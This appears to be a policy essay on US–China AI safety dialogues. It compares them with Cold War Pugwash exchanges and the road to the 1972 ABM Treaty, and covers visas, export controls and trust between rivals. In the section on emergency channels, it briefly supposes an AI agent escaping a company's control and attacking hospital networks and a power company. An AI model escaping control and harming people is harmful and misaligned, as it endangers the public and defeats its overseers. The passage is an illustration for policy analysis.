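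So far the controls seem to affect company staff most. Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, both at Tsinghua, took part in the London meeting of IDAIS in April 2026, after the controls had begun at DeepSeek. Their participation is weak evidence, though, because both are eminent professors and IDAIS has not met since the September regulation took effect.

### Entering the United States

Most Americans can travel abroad without permission, though holders of security clearances must report foreign travel and usually need approval for it. Chinese visitors have more difficulty entering the United States. A consular officer can refer an applicant in a sensitive field for a security review, which may take weeks or months. Proclamation 10043, which President Trump issued in May 2020 and President Biden left in force, bars graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's "military-civil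 fusion" strategy. In May 2025 the State Department said it would "aggressively revoke" the visas of some Chinese students, including those in critical fields, but three months later Trump said that 600,000 Chinese students would be welcome.

The newest restriction is a July 2026 Department of Homeland Security rule that replaced open-ended stays with fixed ones for students, exchange visitors and journalists (The Express Tribune, *US to tighten visa rules for foreign students, exchange visitors and journalists*, 2026). Students would have had to apply for an extension after four years, which is shorter than many doctorates. China hinted at retaliation (Chen, *China hints at retaliation after US tightens student and journalist visa rules*, 2026). A federal judge blocked the rule on 14 September (China Daily, *US judge blocks new stay limits for foreign students, journalists*, 2026) and struck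 it down on 16 November. The government has appealed (the Chinese news site 中国侨网, *特朗普拟限缩国际学生与记者签证期限 联邦法官裁定驳回*, 2026).

These rules matter more for joint research than for dialogues. A professor coming for a three-day meeting would normally use a short-term business visa, which neither the proclamation nor the July rule covers. IDAIS has avoided these rules anyway by holding all five of its meetings in Britain, Italy and China.

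### What the participants may say

American export law still applies when two researchers meet in person. Telling a foreign national in the United States about controlled technology counts as a "deemed export" to that person's country, and may need a licence just as a shipment would. Published work is exempt, and so is most basic research intended for publication. Two professors therefore have little to worry about when they discuss a paper on how models deceive their developers. Whether an engineer can explain how an unreleased model failed depends on the technical detail, and a cautious company lawyer will probably advise saying nothing.

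American suppliers need a licence to send controlled goods or technology to any organisation on the Commerce Department's Entity List. The list does not forbid conversation or joint papers, but universities often avoid listed organisations anyway. The department added Zhipu in January 2025 and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence in March. Zhipu's chief executive and the academy's founding chairman have both signed IDAIS statements, so the listings affect the kind of people who attend dialogues. The Pentagon keeps a separate list of foreign institutions of concern and considers links to them when it awards research grants.

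The nearest modern equivalent to Lacy–Zarubin is the US–China science and technology agreement, which dates from 1979. It lapsed in August 2024, and in December the two governments extended it for five years in a narrower form. The new version covers basic research between government agencies and adds rules on researchers' safety and data sharing. The State Department said it excludes critical and emerging technologies. AI, where contact might matter most, is therefore outside the two countries' only general agreement on scientific cooperation.

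### The NeurIPS dispute

Even a conference outside the United States can fall under American law if an American body runs it. The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), a major annual AI research meeting, is based in California. Its handbook of 23 March 2026 ruled out peer review and publication for people representing sanctioned entities, according to Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026). The handbook linked to a US Treasury search tool that also returned companies under lesser restrictions, such as Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC.

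The China Association for Science and Technology accused the NeurIPS organisers of bringing "political hegemony" into academic exchange (Tang, 2026, *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*). It also announced a boycott, according to The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers*. Some researchers elsewhere refused to review papers.

On 27 March, four days after the handbook came out, the organisers apologised. NeurIPS (2026) blamed a misunderstanding with its lawyers, who had not required so broad a rule, and replaced the link. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* describes a similar episode in 2004, when the Treasury reversed a ruling that would have made journals seek permission to edit papers from embargoed countries. In both cases the restriction was broader than necessary. The 2026 episode shows that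 a compliance error can quickly set off a boycott by a national science body, even though neither government had changed its policy.

### How much contact remains

Even so, Americans and Chinese have far more contact than Americans and Soviets ever had. About 277,000 Chinese students were at American colleges and universities in 2023–24, more than five times the number of Soviet visitors Richmond counts over thirty years.

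*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) reports that American and Chinese researchers write more papers together than researchers from any other two countries. In AI safety, China has been the most common source of foreign co-authors for American researchers since 2017, when it overtook Britain. However, a large majority of American safety papers have no foreign co-author. The comparison also leaves out 2023 and 2024, because the data for those years were incomplete, so it cannot show whether the recent restrictions have reduced joint work.

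### The security case and the reply

Both governments have real reasons for their restrictions. The strongest American reason is that safety research can make models more capable. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings to steer a model's behaviour and has made models both safer and more useful. Tests of whether a model could help build a biological weapon also involve secrets, and a dishonest partner could plant a hidden flaw in shared software. China worries about losing people as well as information. In response to Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company founded in China, Beijing ordered Meta to undo the deal and stopped the co-founders from leaving the country.

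Critics made a similar complaint about Cold War exchanges, which they thought benefited Moscow more. The Soviet Union mostly sent scientists and engineers to American universities, while the Americans it received were largely historians and literary scholars.

The usual reply is that the risk depends on the subject. Bucknall and colleagues conclude that work on verification (ways to check what another party is doing with AI) and on shared protocols may be suitable for cooperation between rivals. Some of them work for the Safe AI Forum, which runs IDAIS, so they have an interest in that conclusion, but they also describe the dangers at length. Travel bans also do little to stop a company from copying a rival's model by distillation, because it can query the model over the internet.

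This reply works well for professors discussing published research, but less well for a senior engineer, who may know which training methods failed and could reveal a lot in an unguarded answer. Some control over such people is reasonable. But under the present Chinese system, organisers cannot find out who needs approval, and the requirement seems to apply to the trip regardless of the meeting's subject.

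Cold War contact between scientists was scarce, but both governments had agreed to it in writing, which gave it much more protection than today's plentiful contact between AI specialists. The agreements listed permitted visits and set a date for the next negotiation. Even so, Moscow expelled visitors in 1960, and Washington let several agreements lapse in 1982. No agreement sets how many Chinese AI specialists may attend a dialogue abroad each year, so either government could reduce the number to zero without breaking a commitment.

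This would affect a separate dialogue between AI companies most. Its Chinese members would need approval to travel even to Singapore or London, and meeting in China would shift the risk to the Americans. In June 2026 the Chinese authorities detained Min Zin, an American political analyst, in Yunnan. The US government says China is holding him improperly, while the Chinese government says he is suspected of breaking the law. An American executive who knows the secrets of an unreleased model would probably consider that case carefully before accepting an invitation to Beijing.

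## How participants come to trust each other

Scientists who obtain permits and visas still have little reason to believe each other at a first meeting. Organisers try to build trust by inviting the same people back, keeping their conversations confidential and giving them technical problems to work on. Participants can also help by being frank about their own side's failings.

### What builds trust at a meeting

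In *International AI safety dialogues*, Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) based their advice for organisers on the history of Pugwash, handbooks on Track II and their own knowledge of AI governance. Heide later co-founded the Safe AI Forum, which supports IDAIS, so the advice is probably a fair guide to the IDAIS organisers' aims.

Repeated meetings let participants compare what a colleague told them last year with what has happened since. Guest and colleagues also recommend shared activities outside the sessions, which seem to have helped at Pugwash. But a colleague's good record is weak evidence about her employer. She may sincerely support a safety measure that her company then ignores, and the others may feel that she misled them. Participants should therefore understand how much influence each of them has in their own organization.

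For confidentiality, Guest and colleagues suggest the Chatham House rule, which lets people use what they hear but not reveal who said it. Participants can then think aloud, and outsiders cannot reject a good idea because of who proposed it. But the rule also makes it harder to hold anyone to what they said, and it does not stop a government from questioning its own citizens when they return.

Technical work gives participants an easy way to check each other's honesty. If a Chinese researcher reports that an open-weight model fails a particular safety test, an American colleague can run the test the same evening. At Pugwash, the main technical subject was a ban on nuclear tests. Nine of the first eleven conferences dealt with it, often by discussing inspection and verification, according to the historian Paul Rubinson's chapter in Kraft and Sachse's *Science, (Anti-)Communism and Diplomacy*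 (2020).

However, the claims that are easiest to check are usually about things already public. Guest and colleagues advise organisers to discourage participants from sharing technical details that could help a rival build more powerful systems. The advice is sensible, but it rules out discussing much of what each side most wants to know.

Candour about one's own side is better evidence of honesty, because a propagandist would avoid it, but it is difficult for anyone who has to report home. On 25 October 1956, two days after the Hungarian uprising began, Russell asked the Soviet chemist Topchiev what he thought of it. Topchiev replied that he could hardly judge, because he had no Soviet newspapers and the English ones contradicted each other.

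### Party instructions and intelligence services

Topchiev had good reason to be careful. Fabian Lüscher, another contributor to Kraft and Sachse's collection, showed from Soviet archives that the Communist Party closely managed its Pugwash delegations. The party's leadership approved all four delegates to the 1957 conference in Nova Scotia. Three were scientists, and the fourth, Vladimir Pavlichenko, worked as Topchiev's translator while monitoring the meeting for the KGB. For the second conference, in 1958, the delegates received twelve pages of directives covering almost every turn the discussion might take. At the third, in Austria, they had orders to condemn American and British operations in the Middle East and to advertise Soviet scientific achievements.

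In Austria, Topchiev read out a telegram from Khrushchev, and several Western scientists took it as proof that the Soviet group merely repeated its government's position. Topchiev reported that his delegation had persuaded them the telegram showed how much influence Soviet scientists had on the government, but he was writing for his superiors at the Academy.

Reports from Cold War scientists' meetings are poor evidence of how well the participants got on. The official statement from the Moscow conference of 1960 called the atmosphere "cordial and constructive", but the Soviet delegation's internal report described arguments with the Americans from the beginning and accused Paul Doty of provoking several of them. Soviet scientists may have exaggerated the quarrels because they had to show that they had defended the party line. The conference organisers had reason to play down any arguments.

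Lüscher argues that men like Topchiev were loyal both to the party and to their foreign colleagues. In 1959 Szilard sent Khrushchev, through Topchiev, a paper defending the "balance of terror", which was contrary to Soviet policy. Topchiev passed it to the Central Committee with a scathing summary. But he advised against publishing the paper, because a Soviet newspaper would have had to attack it, which would have hurt relations with a fellow participant. This advice helped protect the relationship but required little sacrifice from Topchiev.

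Sakharov thought that party discipline made Pugwash much less valuable. In a 1982 letter to Pugwash, he called the Soviet delegates "well-disciplined functionaries of one gigantic bureaucratic machine", according to *Two Letters to the Pugwash*, a 2026 conference paper. The American physicist Victor Weisskopf agreed that Soviet participants always spoke for their government, but he saw an advantage in it because they could take what he told them straight to policymakers in Moscow.

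Roldugina's *The Cold War and the Soviet KGB's Same-Sex Entrapment Operations* uses declassified British and American sources to show that the KGB routinely targeted male Western visitors, particularly scholars, for sexual entrapment in the 1950s and 1960s. The findings are not specific to Pugwash, but anyone who had heard of the practice would have been wary of the informal socialising that is supposed to build trust.

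There is less evidence of CIA involvement. In early 1967 the *New York Times* reported that the agency had secretly funded many student, academic and research organisations. Bernard Feld, the physicist who chaired the American Pugwash group, assured colleagues that the foundations the CIA had used as fronts had all refused to fund Pugwash. He joked that the agency must have thought the group "either too unreliable or too ineffectual". But British officials learned in 1965 that the State Department discreetly briefed American participants and sent no representative, so that it could disown any conclusions it disliked.

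### Western suspicion of Pugwash

American scientists also faced suspicion at home. A 1961 Senate subcommittee report by Senator Thomas Dodd portrayed them as dupes of Soviet propaganda. Rubinson notes that Dodd relied on admiring articles in left-wing publications such as the *Daily Worker*. Some scientists had doubts too. Of 66 members of the US National Academy of Sciences who answered an early survey, 13 opposed the meetings because they distrusted Soviet intentions or doubted that scientists were fit to discuss disarmament.

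Critics had a stronger case against the statements that Pugwash published after its private discussions. In 1964, after a conference at Karlovy Vary in Czechoslovakia, Pugwash's Continuing Committee announced that one working group unanimously opposed an American plan for a shared NATO nuclear force. Llewellyn Thompson, the US ambassador at large for Soviet affairs, called the conference "a one-sided endorsement of Soviet policies". Feld answered that talking to some of the best minds in Eastern Europe was well worth an occasional propaganda success for Moscow.

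The physicist Alvin Weinberg warned Feld not to dismiss the complaint, because Weinberg had seen the Soviet delegates insist on their own wording. In 1967 Steven Muller, a political scientist at Cornell, proposed confining the polemics to a plenary session to keep them out of the working groups, where the useful exchanges took place. It is unclear whether Pugwash tried this. IDAIS also publishes statements, so it is open to the same complaint.

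### Vietnam and Czechoslovakia

Many Western scientists agreed with Soviet delegates about the Vietnam War. Before the Venice conference of 1965, Rotblat expected the Russians to want a public statement on the war and worried that it would damage Pugwash in the United States. At Venice, Feld defended his government more than usual because he thought Washington regarded the conference as a test. He thought the Soviets should show some regard for the problems Americans faced at home, and he recognised that the statements caused problems for Soviet scientists as well. Guest and colleagues recommend this kind of understanding, but it did not help Feld with the State Department, which disliked the Venice statements too.

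Contacts were still good enough in 1967 for scientists to attempt the Vietnam back channel, code-named PENNSYLVANIA. British Pugwash (2025) quotes McNamara's later praise for it, but also mentions that he became a Pugwash participant, so he was not impartial.

Soviet-led troops invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968, a few weeks before the eighteenth Pugwash conference met in Nice. Doty, whom the Soviet delegation had accused of provoking arguments eight years earlier, wrote a paper that said "End the Vietnam War. Get out of Czechoslovakia." As an American professor, he could write this and keep his job, but a Soviet delegate would have been in serious trouble for writing the second sentence. The conference's statement called for the complete withdrawal of American forces from Vietnam.

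About six months after the invasion, members of Pugwash's executive committee met in Moscow to plan the next conference, which took place later that year at Sochi on the Black Sea. In a memo in the archive file *Nineteenth Conference, Sochi, USSR, 1969 February-1971 January*, Feld told his American colleagues that the Moscow gathering had been "a useful meeting" on the whole. These meetings show that the organisation survived the invasion, but not that trust did, because members can go on meeting after they have stopped believing each other.

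### Trusting a person and trusting a state

Jerome Wiesner's experience shows why the two should be kept separate. After the 1960 Moscow conference, he told the State Department that the Soviets were willing to work with Kennedy on a test ban. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. At Senate hearings in 1963, opponents of the test ban treaty accused the Soviet scientists of lying to him.

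The Soviet scientists may well have been sincere, since Khrushchev did not tell his own weapons scientists that tests would resume until July 1961, more than seven months after the conference. Wiesner seems to have thought no worse of his Soviet colleagues, and in 1987 he wrote that his "very good relationships" with them had been important to his work on the test ban. He could reasonably trust them to tell him what they knew, but they could not make promises for Khrushchev.

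Dean Rusk, the US secretary of state, told senators that the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty was "not standing upon the foundation of trust". The treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could largely detect them from outside the other's territory. It allowed tests underground, where the US and Soviet governments could not agree on inspections.

### Mutual interest in place of trust

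Americans in today's dialogues make similarly modest claims. Edelman told Brookings in July 2026 that the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue takes place in a context "not of mutual trust, but of mutual interest". He said neither government trusts the other on AI, but both worry that terrorists or criminals will use it for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and that the two countries could end up in a conflict neither wants.

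Ryan Hass, who has taken part for as long as Edelman, described progress as "very jagged": some meetings seem to achieve nothing, and then one is suddenly much more productive. If he is right, a funder or official who judges a dialogue by its most recent meeting could easily end it too soon. But organisers of a failing dialogue could say the same thing, and neither man gave an example of sudden progress that an outsider could check.

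Edelman did mention one example of candour. He has heard Chinese participants say that AI is moving too fast for even their own government to keep up, which Americans often say about the US government. The admission is mild, but a government trying to look strong would be unlikely to script it.

Chinese scholars also prefer limited aims. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a May 2026 newsletter, summarises what several of them wrote around the time of President Trump's visit to Beijing. Xiao Qian, Edelman's Chinese counterpart in the dialogue, called a sweeping framework for cooperation "unrealistic". She argued that talk of an AI race increases mistrust, and that one country could mistake the other's malfunctioning system for a deliberate attack. She suggested technical exchanges on how to evaluate AI safety, exercises in which both sides work through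 the same scenario, and agreement on what terms mean.

Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai put more weight on equal treatment. She wanted both sides to share information about incidents and ways of testing models, but said China would not accept "being folded passively" into rules the United States had written alone. She also warned against using security as an excuse to restrict civilian AI, open-source models or the movement of researchers. An American who proposes a shared safety standard may therefore need to let Chinese colleagues help write it, even if the American draft is technically sound.

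### What each side suspects

Americans suspect that China uses safety talks to stall and to gain technology. McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under President Biden, makes this accusation bluntly in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. He writes that the Americans sent technical experts to the official 2024 talks in Geneva to discuss shared risks, while the Chinese sent diplomats who complained about controls on chip exports. He believes that Beijing cares more about catching up than about safety, and he cites chip smuggling and distillation as evidence.

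Hass, who called the same meeting "shambolic", instead blamed poor preparation, which left the two sides with different expectations of the agenda. Both explanations could be partly true. Better preparation would help with the problem Hass describes, but would do little if the Chinese government had come mainly for chips.

The suspicion became a formal accusation on 8 September 2026, when three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, said six Chinese firms had run "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by distillation (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). The six included DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. The agencies added that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. China called the accusation "groundless".

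People in Beijing suspect that safety is a pretext for holding China back. George Chen of The Asia Group, an American consultancy, told Lim and Kok that China sees Washington's "zero sum" thinking as the main problem. American statements give some grounds for the suspicion. In an essay published on 12 September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slowdown on safety grounds and also wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world. McGuire wants to combine a safety dialogue with "maximum pressure", meaning export controls tight enough to widen the American lead. A Chinese official could read that as proof that the dialogue is part of an effort to contain China.

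Dialogue participants can do little about any of this. Neither Chinese nor American professors can lift export controls or stop companies from querying American models, but they can explain which of their own government's complaints are serious and which are mainly for domestic audiences. Hass said he had met scepticism about Track II inside and outside government, and these explanations are unlikely to win over the sceptics because their results are so hard to see.

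### Whether trust is necessary

Chen thinks substantive results "will come only after mutual trust is built". Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, disagrees. Commenting on the American proposal for an incident channel, he told Lim and Kok that recognising shared vulnerabilities is enough, and that the two countries do not need to establish strategic trust first.

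Sun is right that two governments can set up an emergency channel without trusting each other. Neither has to believe the other to name a contact and agree on how to classify an emergency. Using the channel is harder, because someone has to decide whether to act on a warning. Roughly, acting makes sense when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the probability that the warning is true, *L* is the loss that acting would prevent and *C* is the cost of acting.

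Suppose a Chinese official warns Washington that an AI agent has escaped from a company's control and is attacking hospital networks. If ignoring a true warning could mean a loss of 1,000 units, and checking the hospitals' systems a loss of 10, checking is worthwhile even if the Americans think there is only a 2 per cent chance that the warning is true. Shared vulnerability is enough reason to check. Now suppose the agent has already attacked an American power company, and the official says it was an accident and asks Washington not to retaliate. Retaliating over a real accident could again mean a loss of 1,000 units. If holding back would mean a loss of 600 whether or not the official is telling the truth, because it might encourage other attackers, the Americans would need to be more than 60 per cent sure that it was an accident to justify holding back.

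Personal trust between experts could help governments decide whether to believe each other's accounts of an accident. An American engineer who has worked with her Chinese counterpart for years may know whether he would sign a false account, and can tell her government. Participants in the Green-Land exercise in Thailand thought that a country's safety record could also help.

Agreements to limit AI development require the most trust, because a country that delayed a frontier model while its rival cheated could lose its lead. McGuire thinks such an agreement would be impossible to verify. If he is right, the two governments could not rely on verification, the solution Rusk offered the Senate in 1963, and would need far more trust than they have now.

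## How Cold War scientists reached their leaders

Scientists who trusted each other still had to get their ideas to the people who could act on them. The best-documented attempt began in early 1964, when American scientists told Soviet colleagues at a Pugwash conference that defences against ballistic missiles would speed up the arms race. Eight years later the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which strictly limited such defences. Documents and memoirs trace the idea most of the way from the conference to the treaty, but they do not prove that the scientists caused the treaty.

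The argument starts from deterrence, which depends on each country being able to strike back after a nuclear attack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country needs 100 warheads to reach their targets, and that its rival deploys 200 interceptors. Cautious planners will assume that every interceptor works, so they will increase their arsenal to 300 warheads. If half the interceptors then miss, 200 warheads will arrive, and the rival will be worse off than if it had built no defences.

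### From Udaipur to the Politburo

The 1964 conference met in Udaipur, India, from 27 January to 1 February. The engineer Jack Ruina and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann presented a paper there on missile defence and the arms race. Until 1963, Ruina had run the Pentagon agency that paid for much of the American research on missile defence.

Mikhail Millionshchikov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, recalled at a later meeting that he had heard Ruina argue in 1964 for a ban on defences. He said the Soviet side had opposed the idea and had not even thought it worth analysing. His remarks are in the American minutes of that meeting, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *U.S.-Soviet Discussions* (1967).

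American officials had already begun to make a similar case. On 16 January 1964, eleven days before the conference opened, William Foster, director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, had lunch with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. According to Dobrynin's memoirs, quoted by the former Soviet negotiator Yuri Nazarkin (2021), Foster suggested that both countries give up major missile defences, which he thought would cost at least $15 billion to $20 billion.

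The same month, the United States proposed a verified freeze on both offensive and defensive strategic weapons at the disarmament talks in Geneva. Moscow therefore heard about limiting defences first from officials and then from scientists within a few weeks. The science journalist John Maddox called the Soviet response to the proposal lukewarm in that July's Pugwash newsletter (1964), and pointed out that a freeze would have kept the Soviet Union behind in strategic weapons.

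The best account of what happened next in Moscow comes from the Soviet diplomat Roland Timerbaev (2023). In *On Libya Antimissile defense*, he recalled that his superior at the Foreign Ministry, Kirill Novikov, told him to collect all the American approaches on the subject, some made to officials and others to scholars who took part in Pugwash. In late 1965 or early 1966, Timerbaev used them to draft a note asking the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, to have the relevant agencies study the question. The foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, crossed out a three-month deadline and signed the note on the spot.

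The note alarmed Aleksandr Shchukin, a radio engineer, academician and one of the main thinkers behind the Soviet missile defence programme. He also held a senior post in the Military-Industrial Commission, which oversaw weapons production. He called Timerbaev to the Kremlin several times and asked sarcastically how anyone could forbid defence. Even so, on 18 March 1966 Moscow told Dobrynin to sound out the Americans on limiting missile defences together with offensive weapons. Foster was unenthusiastic about combining the two.

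An argument that a Soviet scientist heard at Udaipur could therefore have reached the Politburo in about two years, through Timerbaev, Novikov and Gromyko. Timerbaev wrote his account about four decades later and did not name the scholars. He also seems to have misremembered the technology, since he wrote that the United States already had missiles with several independently aimed warheads, although it did not test them until 1968. But he had no obvious reason to exaggerate the role of Pugwash, which he mentions only in passing. His account is good evidence that the scientists' messages were in the file, though it does not show how much they added to the official ones.

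### The route in Washington

American scientists could advise the president directly through the President's Science Advisory Committee. President Eisenhower set it up in 1957, shortly after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. It had about eighteen part-time members, mostly from universities, and the president's full-time science adviser chaired it. Members could study secret weapons programmes and give the president an opinion that did not come from the Pentagon.

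The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which Congress created in 1961, gave scientists a second route to the president. It employed scientists, and its director, William Foster, could advise the president directly. Some people, including the Cornell chemist Franklin Long, served both in the agency and on the President's Science Advisory Committee. Jerome Wiesner, who chaired the committee under Kennedy, also attended Pugwash meetings, so he could tell the president directly what a Soviet colleague had said.

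In January 1967 President Johnson called in his past and present science advisers and the Pentagon's research directors to ask whether a missile defence would work and whether he should deploy one. One of them, the physicist Herbert York, later wrote that they all answered no for a defence against a Soviet attack. In March an American official told NATO allies that defences on both sides would probably end in a stalemate at a "higher, costlier, and perhaps more dangerous level", according to the transcript *NAC ABM Briefing* (1967).

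Johnson still decided to build a limited missile defence system. The Joint Chiefs of Staff and many members of Congress wanted one, and he faced an election in 1968. In September 1967 his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, explained in a speech how each side's weapons provoked the other to build more, and then announced a "thin" defence against China. The scientists had excellent access and the president took them seriously, but they could not protect him from the political damage of following their advice.

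Washington also had a better source than the scientists on Soviet thinking. In February 1967 the Soviet premier, Aleksei Kosygin, discussed missile defence in London with Harold Wilson, the British prime minister. A senior American diplomat sent the British account to the White House. In his covering letter (State Department, 1967), he called the account the "best and deepest insight" so far into how Soviet leaders saw the issue. The letter went to Walt Rostow, who had attended the 1960 Pugwash conference in Moscow and could have judged the value of the scientists' reports for himself.

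### Glassboro and Moscow, 1967

Kosygin met Johnson and McNamara at Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967. McNamara later recalled that when he argued for limiting missile defences, Kosygin became angry and said that defence was moral and offence immoral. Moscow had already authorised the soundings of March 1966, so Kosygin was probably rejecting limits on defences alone. His anger need not mean that three years of American arguments had achieved nothing.

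By October Kosygin seems to have allowed scientists to discuss the subject. Paul Doty, who led the American side of the Soviet–American Disarmament Study Group, had been invited to Moscow to discuss how new missiles and defences affected the strategic balance. Doty (1967) wrote to the US Defense Department that the Americans had heard Kosygin had cleared the idea, but admitted he could not be sure how the channel connected to Soviet decision-makers.

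Doty also needed a new contact. He had kept Washington informed through Foster, through Llewellyn Thompson and others at the State Department, and through John McNaughton at the Pentagon. McNaughton had died in a plane crash in July, and Doty had to ask who would replace him.

On 5 December members of the American group met officials from the arms control agency, the State Department and elsewhere. According to *Notes from Washington Meeting* (1967), nearly all of the group thought they could be most useful in Moscow by getting the Soviet government to agree to official talks. Washington had already proposed such talks and was waiting for an answer.

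Seven Americans met ten Soviet participants in Moscow on 28–30 December. The Americans included Doty, Wiesner, Ruina, Long and Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor and White House consultant. Shchukin, Timerbaev's critic, sat at the table. Nine more Soviets sat in the back row as observers and did not speak. The National Security Archive's *Participants in the December 1967 SADS conference in Moscow* identifies one observer as the general who handled arms control for the General Staff, one as a deputy chairman of the Military-Industrial Commission and another as a KGB colonel. With these observers present, the Soviet participants hardly needed to report to the General Staff, the Commission or the KGB.

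The minutes contain evidence of both change and resistance. The Soviet agenda included "ways of reducing" missile defences and "keeping them thin", which is hard to reconcile with a belief that all defence is good. Yet Shchukin again argued that improving defences was perfectly moral. He also disagreed when George Rathjens, an American weapons analyst, told him that the United States was putting multiple warheads on its missiles in response to Soviet defences. Lev Artsimovich, the physicist who led Soviet research on nuclear fusion, said his side did not distinguish between thin and thick systems.

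Several Soviet participants thought it was the Americans who had changed their position. The historian Vladimir Khvostov welcomed their willingness to discuss offence and defence together, which he said was very different from what he had heard at Udaipur. Millionshchikov agreed, and said that after the destruction of the Second World War, the Soviet side could not have justified a ban on defences alone to its own public. The Americans had changed their emphasis, although their government's freeze proposal of January 1964 had already covered both offensive and defensive weapons.

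Millionshchikov also gave a rare glimpse of how an academician dealt with his leaders. He could expect a hearing, but he was not ready to take the American ideas to them because he would be "examined as if he were a student" and could not yet answer their questions. The two delegations therefore drew up a list of twelve questions for further study, including how to limit defences, how to weigh them against offensive missiles and how to check compliance.

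The formal channel for reporting on such meetings went through the Academy to the party's Central Committee. Millionshchikov chaired the Soviet Pugwash committee, and Artsimovich sat on the Academy's governing presidium, so both were well placed to use it. What the Americans told the two men about missile defence is much better documented than what the two men told the Soviet leadership.

### From official talks to the treaty

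In June 1968 Gromyko publicly accepted talks on limiting both offensive and defensive weapons. Johnson and Kosygin then agreed in an exchange of messages to announce the talks on 1 July, when the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature. The invasion of Czechoslovakia in August delayed the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, which did not begin until November 1969.

Scientists kept discussing the subject while they waited. In February 1969, Feld suggested that the next Pugwash conference discuss a freeze on offensive and defensive missiles (*Proposals for Sochi agenda*, 1969). By then the governments had agreed to negotiate, so Pugwash was supporting an official process and no longer had to start one.

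In 1970 the Americans proposed limiting each country's missile defences to the area around its capital. Kissinger, by then President Nixon's national security adviser, apparently expected the Soviets to refuse. But according to the National Security Archive, Soviet leaders had decided that a race in missile defences was not in their interest, and the proposal would have let them keep the system around Moscow. Nixon and Kissinger then spent about a year trying to get more sites for the United States.

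Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty in Moscow on 26 May 1972. It allowed each country two sites with up to 100 interceptors at each. *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (Burr, 2001) records that Kissinger told members of Congress the next month that limiting defences would reduce the incentive to deploy more offensive weapons. The Udaipur paper had made essentially the same argument, and Kissinger had heard several Americans make it in Moscow in 1967.

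Shchukin took a similar path. He joined the Soviet delegation to the arms talks, and Paul Nitze, an American negotiator, later described working out limits on radars with him there. Shchukin had once asked how anyone could forbid defence, but he helped to write a treaty that largely did so. He may have changed his mind or been carrying out his government's new policy.

### How much the scientists contributed

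Emanuel Adler and Matthew Evangelista are among the main scholars who have argued that the scientists had influence. In 1992 Adler, a political scientist, argued that American experts developed the theory of arms control and that it then spread to the Soviet Union. According to Kraft and Sachse, he called Pugwash a "switchboard" that connected people on both sides. Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) paid more attention to who held power in Moscow. Kraft and colleagues credit him with showing when outside expertise could have an effect there, including in the preparation of the ABM Treaty.

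The German researcher Bernd Kubbig is the most openly enthusiastic. The subtitle of his *Kommunikatoren im Kalten Krieg* (1996) presents the scientists' work on the treaty as a political success story. In an article, Kubbig (1998) called them "icebreakers" during the Cold War and the Vietnam War.

Participants make similar claims. Tim Street, secretary of British Pugwash, writes that members heard new arguments at Pugwash events and then influenced their governments' positions. When President Reagan revived missile defence in 1983, Soviet scientists wrote an open letter to American colleagues. The physicist Frank von Hippel, who helped to answer it, said in Peace Magazine's *How They Ended an Arms Race* (2025) that the Soviet scientists had in effect recalled the discussions that led to the 1972 treaty and asked whether the Americans had changed their minds. The letter suggests that Soviet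 scientists still accepted the argument against missile defence, but they had an interest in remembering their own discussions as important.

There are at least four other explanations for the treaty, and each accounts for part of it.

Both governments had a financial reason to stop. Timerbaev wrote that a Soviet system would have meant spending billions of roubles for nothing. But Foster had told Dobrynin about the cost in January 1964, four years before Soviet leaders publicly accepted talks, so cost alone does not explain the timing well.

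Technical failure is a stronger explanation. The Soviet Union built only about half of the interceptor launchers it had planned around Moscow. American planners had set aside about a tenth of their land-based missiles to destroy Soviet missile defences and also knew ways to get warheads past them, according to Unredacted's *Declassified SAC History Indicates Massive Nuclear Strikes Planned Against Soviet Anti-Missile Sites* (2017). Soviet engineers could have discovered their system's weaknesses without attending a Pugwash conference.

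Satellites made a treaty practical because each side could count the other's launchers and large radars without sending inspectors. The need for inspectors had limited the test ban of 1963. But satellites do not explain why either side wanted to limit defences.

Parity best explains the timing. In 1964, as Maddox noted, a freeze would have left the Soviet Union far behind. By about 1970 it had more intercontinental missiles than the United States and could accept limits without being left inferior. However, parity would also have allowed an agreement that limited offensive missiles but not defences.

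In December 1970 Soviet negotiators proposed an agreement on missile defences only, although four years earlier their government had insisted on dealing with offence and defence together. The reversal is good evidence that Soviet leaders no longer regarded defence as harmless, but it does not show who persuaded them. The United States had begun to build a system with better technology, and Soviet leaders might have wanted to stop it even if they had never heard of the scientists' discussions at Udaipur.

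Soviet scientists could also reach the American conclusion without attending these meetings. Andrei Sakharov had not taken part in Pugwash, though he may have read American arguments. In July 1967, a month after Glassboro, he wrote to urge the party leadership to accept the American offer to halt missile defences. The historian Gennady Gorelik described the letter in 1999. The party refused to let Sakharov publish his views.

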